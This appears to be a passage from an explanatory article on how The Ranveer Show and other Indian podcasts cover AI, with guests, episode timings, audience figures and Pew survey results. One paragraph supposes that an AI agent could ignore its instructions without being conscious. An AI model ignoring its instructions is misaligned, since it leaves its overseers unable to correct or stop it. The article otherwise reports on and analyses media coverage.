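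Workers can't solve some of the problem themselves. A listener can learn to use an agent over a weekend, but only companies can decide to keep training graduates whose work AI could do more cheaply, and only the state can pay people while they look for other work. Most Indian workers have no unemployment insurance, so those who retrain after losing a job usually rely on their own or their family's savings.

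## How much of the show is about AI, and who heard it

Mehra's interview is unusual for The Ranveer Show because it is entirely about AI. Allahbadia more often brings up AI for a few minutes with a guest whose main subject is something else, such as foreign policy, space or personal finance.

My Podcast Data reproduces the notes for 49 English episodes from the middle months of 2023 and 2024. Four of these episodes have timestamped topics on AI, totaling about 24 minutes out of roughly 70 hours of conversation, or a little over 0.5%. Audible has notes for eight more English episodes from April and May 2025, on subjects from the conflict with Pakistan to dictators and mantras, and none of those notes mention AI.

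AI comes up more often in the recent Hindi notes. Four of the 16 episodes published between 21 March and about 10 June 2026 mention it, though Mehra's episode accounts for nearly all the time spent on it. Sixteen episodes of one series are too few to compare with 57 of the other, but AI may well have become a more common subject as more Indians used it.

The table lists the episodes that have AI in their title, notes or write-up.

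| Date | Series | Guest | Time on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| About March 2023 | English, probably no. 288 | Rajiv Malhotra, author | Main theme, no timing |
| April 2023 | English | Abhijit Chavda, geopolitical commentator | Three of eight headings, no timing |
| 8 June 2023 | English no. 310 | Abhijit Iyer-Mitra, defence analyst | 4 minutes |
| 16 June 2023 | English no. 314 | S. Jaishankar, foreign minister | 3 minutes |
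| 24 June 2023 | English no. 316 | Rajeev Chandrasekhar, technology minister | 8 minutes |
| About September 2023 | English | Abhijit Chavda | In the title, no timing |
| 22 August 2024 | English no. 435 | S. Somanath, head of ISRO | 9 minutes, with robotics |
| 27 March 2026 | Hindi no. 483 | Ansh Mehra, AI teacher | Whole episode, 85 minutes |
| 22 May 2026 | Hindi no. 506 | Niraj Rai, geneticist | Under 3 minutes |
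| 2 June 2026 | Hindi no. 508 | Sanjay Kathuria, financial educator | 3.5 minutes |
| Early June 2026 | Hindi | Basesh Gala, investor | In the notes, no timing |

The table is certainly incomplete. By June 2026 the two series had passed a combined thousand numbered episodes, and the notes behind these counts cover only 73 of them, or about 7 percent. The biggest gap is the Hindi series before March 2026, and everything after about 10 June 2026 is also missing. For some other weeks there are only titles, which are a poor guide, since the title of Somanath's episode doesn't mention AI. A July 2023 Hindi episode about the future, with the entrepreneur Ritesh Malik, may belong in the table, but there are no notes to confirm that he discussed AI.

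None of the guests in these lists works on AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent loss of control and other serious failures.

### Chavda on chatbots and robot dogs

After Malhotra and Mehra, Abhijit Chavda probably gave AI the most attention. BeerBiceps' write-up of his interview, *Abhijit Chavda UNFILTERED* (2023), is mostly short quotations. It doesn't always make clear who is speaking, but most of the quotations seem to be his.

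Chavda calls AI a boon and expects it to speed up the search for new medicines, especially antibiotics for infections that resist existing ones. He describes a neural network as an attempt to recreate the brain's network. People give it data until it picks up the patterns.

The dangers discussed under the heading "Dark Side Of AI" are loss of work and misuse. The prediction about work is that AI will replace many creative professions by the end of the decade. The warnings about misuse are that someone could program a robot dog to work as a "terminator", and that an "evil person" could use the technology to do more evil.

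The conversation came close to the topic of losing control of AI when it turned to chatbots that answer as if they were self-aware after users have "gaslighted" them. Users can push a chatbot into playing a role like this. Whether an AI system is conscious is a separate question from whether people can correct or stop it, because an agent could ignore its instructions without being aware of anything.

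The prediction about antibiotics was good. A month later, researchers at McMaster University and MIT reported that a machine-learning model had helped them find abaucin, a compound that works in mice against a dangerous drug-resistant bacterium. It is still a long way from being a medicine. The write-up's claim that versions of ChatGPT differ mainly in how much data they learned from was a fair simplification in 2023. Since then, developers have also improved models a lot by giving them more time to work on each problem.

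Chavda came back later that year to discuss AI and quantum computing. Allahbadia calls the conversation "absolutely mind-blowing" in a short teaser, BeerBiceps' *Quantum Computing, AI, and the Future of Humanity*, which includes none of Chavda's arguments.

### A few minutes with ministers and scientists

Three of the English discussions took place within about two weeks in June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release. Iyer-Mitra talked about the future of AI for four minutes in an episode on North Korea and China. Jaishankar spent slightly less time on AI's role in geopolitics.

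Chandrasekhar was then a junior minister for electronics and information technology, so he had more influence over AI policy than anyone else in the table. AI took up about a ninth of his episode. One of the timed topics is "Why Artificial Intelligence wasn't introduced in India", which was a sensitive subject that month because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just told an audience in Delhi that a small Indian team had no hope of competing with his company at training large models. The notes don't include the minister's explanation.

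Somanath's opinions on AI and robotics aren't in the notes either, but ISRO has practical reasons to care about both. The Chandrayaan-3 lander had to guide itself down to the Moon in August 2023 because controllers on Earth could not steer it quickly enough. ISRO has also built a humanoid robot, Vyommitra, to fly in its crew capsule before astronauts do. Machines like these do a narrow job that engineers can specify and rehearse, which makes them easier to test than a general-purpose chatbot.

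Rai's May 2026 segment was about AI and genetic engineering. Researchers worry about misuse in this area more than in most, because a system that helps design a useful protein might also help design a harmful one. BeerBiceps lists the segment between one on the strength of chimpanzees and one on how mood changes the body, so there was little time to discuss misuse.

The brain surgeon Alok Sharma returned to The Ranveer Show on 23 May 2025 for an episode titled "The Scary REALITY Of Brain Chips". A brain chip is an implant that records signals from nerve cells, which software translates into actions such as moving a cursor. The software usually relies on machine learning, so AI may have come up. But the episode is not in the table, because only its title is available and the main risks of an implant are surgical harm and the loss of very private data.

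### Guests who go unchallenged

The Chavda write-up also shows that false claims can get through when a host mostly listens. Under the heading "Truth About Covid Vaccine", BeerBiceps quotes the false claim that Covid vaccines used abroad "have killed more people than the covid virus". Countries have reported more than seven million Covid deaths to the World Health Organization, and deaths caused by the vaccines are very rare. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccination prevented more than 14 million deaths in its first year.

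Allahbadia may have objected in the recording, but his website published the vaccine claim without a correction, between a passage on AI and antibiotics and one on who should be prime minister. A newcomer to both subjects could not easily have told that the explanation of neural networks was roughly right and the vaccine claim was badly wrong.

His interviews with politicians raise a different problem. In June 2023 he interviewed three ministers in eleven days, and MyGov, the government's platform for reaching citizens, co-presented the one with the foreign minister, Jaishankar. The government was unlikely to want a hostile interview with its own minister, though nothing in the notes suggests that officials chose the questions.

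Allahbadia knew that journalists might see this differently. The following month he hosted Smita Prakash, a journalist with more than twenty years' experience. According to the notes in My Podcast Data, they spent several minutes on the gap between journalists and content creators, then almost three minutes on interviewing cabinet ministers.

He has defended his style as a way of keeping difficult subjects relatable, and some of his audience like it. One reader praised the "simplicity" of Allahbadia's words in a comment on the Chavda write-up. A gentle host can also attract guests who would refuse a tougher interview, and give them time to explain themselves. This works well when the guest is careful. But the same reader called Chavda a genius, and people with that much faith in a guest most need the host to check the guest's claims.

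### What other Indian podcasts do

Podcasters also have a commercial reason to let their guests talk. *How podcaster Raj Shamani surpassed Joe Rogan and Steven Bartlett on YouTube* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Shamani, who hosts *Figuring Out*, has a ten-person team, helped by AI agents, that tests what makes people click, watch and subscribe. The team found that viewers were more likely to leave if Shamani spoke more than his guest in the first seven minutes, so he now opens with a short question. A short question can still be hard, but a host who has to explain why a guest is wrong will use up some of those minutes.

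Shamani's team also uses AI to study what the audience wants, vet possible guests and write research briefs of 30 to 40 pages, with about 100 suggested questions. A host who is willing to interrupt could use this preparation to catch overstated claims.

Shamani has interviewed Altman, who knows much more about building AI than any guest in the table but also runs a company that sells it. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, had a similar commercial interest when he said on the investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast in November 2025 that work would become optional within twenty years.

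Other AI episodes of *Figuring Out* are closer to Allahbadia's. In episode 469, Varun Limaye, a co-founder of Mesa School of Business, discusses how AI will create new jobs and why startups fail. Shamani directs viewers to a link to the school in his introduction, according to Cockatoo's transcript. Like Mehra, Limaye is hopeful about careers and sells training.

Viewers who want to hear a specialist with no product to sell can find one in *Beyond Superintelligence* (Singh and Kapoor, 2025), a podcast episode from the think tank Carnegie India on exaggerated hopes and fears about AI. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*, regards AI as a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet, whose effects will spread gradually over decades. AI systems have since improved faster than that comparison suggests, though businesses have been slower to reorganise around them. Kapoor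 would have been a useful guest to put opposite Malhotra, who expected AI to start colonising countries by 2030.

### Subscribers and views

Around the time of the February 2025 affair, Allahbadia's Hindi channel had roughly 10 million YouTube subscribers and BeerBiceps, his English channel, had roughly 8 million. Many people probably subscribe to both, so adding the two figures would exaggerate his reach. Shamani's channel has since become bigger than either was then. According to Sataua, it passed 22 million subscribers in November 2026, after gaining 8 million that year.

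Views are a better measure of the audience than subscriber counts, because subscribers don't watch every video. In March 2025, Invidious, an alternative website for watching YouTube, listed 55 videos from the Hindi channel, covering about seven months. The least popular had 150,000 views and the most popular had 6 million. The median was 1.4 million, and thirty had more than a million.

View counts vary widely with the subject or the guest. An interview about the horror film *Tumbbad* had 2.7 million views, while one with the football captain Gurpreet Sandhu, published at about the same time, had 508,000. The list doesn't show where AI falls in that range, because almost all its videos lack titles, so none can be matched to an AI episode, and Mehra's interview came out a year later. If that interview did as well as the median video, more than a million views would be a reasonable guess, but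 there is no published figure here to check it against.

Even exact view counts wouldn't show how many people heard the shorter discussions of AI. Somanath got to AI 80 minutes into his episode, so someone who came for the discussion of aliens and left after half an hour counted as a view without hearing about AI. YouTube's figures also leave out people who listened on Spotify and other audio services.

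### Opinion in India

In 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries about AI, including more than 28,000 outside the United States. Only 14 percent of Indian adults said they had heard or read "a lot" about AI, compared with about half of adults in Japan and the United States. In India, 89 percent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, the highest share Pew reported.

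These two answers suggest that the public is confident in its government and not yet very familiar with AI. They don't measure fear of any particular danger. Someone who trusts India to regulate AI may still expect to lose a job to it, and may never have heard of the risk of humans losing control of it.

The survey can't show whether Allahbadia's friendly interviews with ministers contributed to that confidence. Pew sampled the whole adult population, most of whom had probably never watched him, and didn't ask about podcasts. Even if his viewers turned out to trust the government more than other Indians do, they might have felt that way before they subscribed. View counts can't show whether he changed anyone's mind either, because people choose what to watch. Someone who clicks on a video about multiplying their income with AI is probably already hopeful about AI.

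Researchers could test whether an episode changes minds by randomly assigning some people to watch Mehra's interview and others to watch one about cricket. They would ask both groups the same questions about AI beforehand and again a few weeks later, to see whether any difference lasted. No one appears to have tried this with The Ranveer Show.
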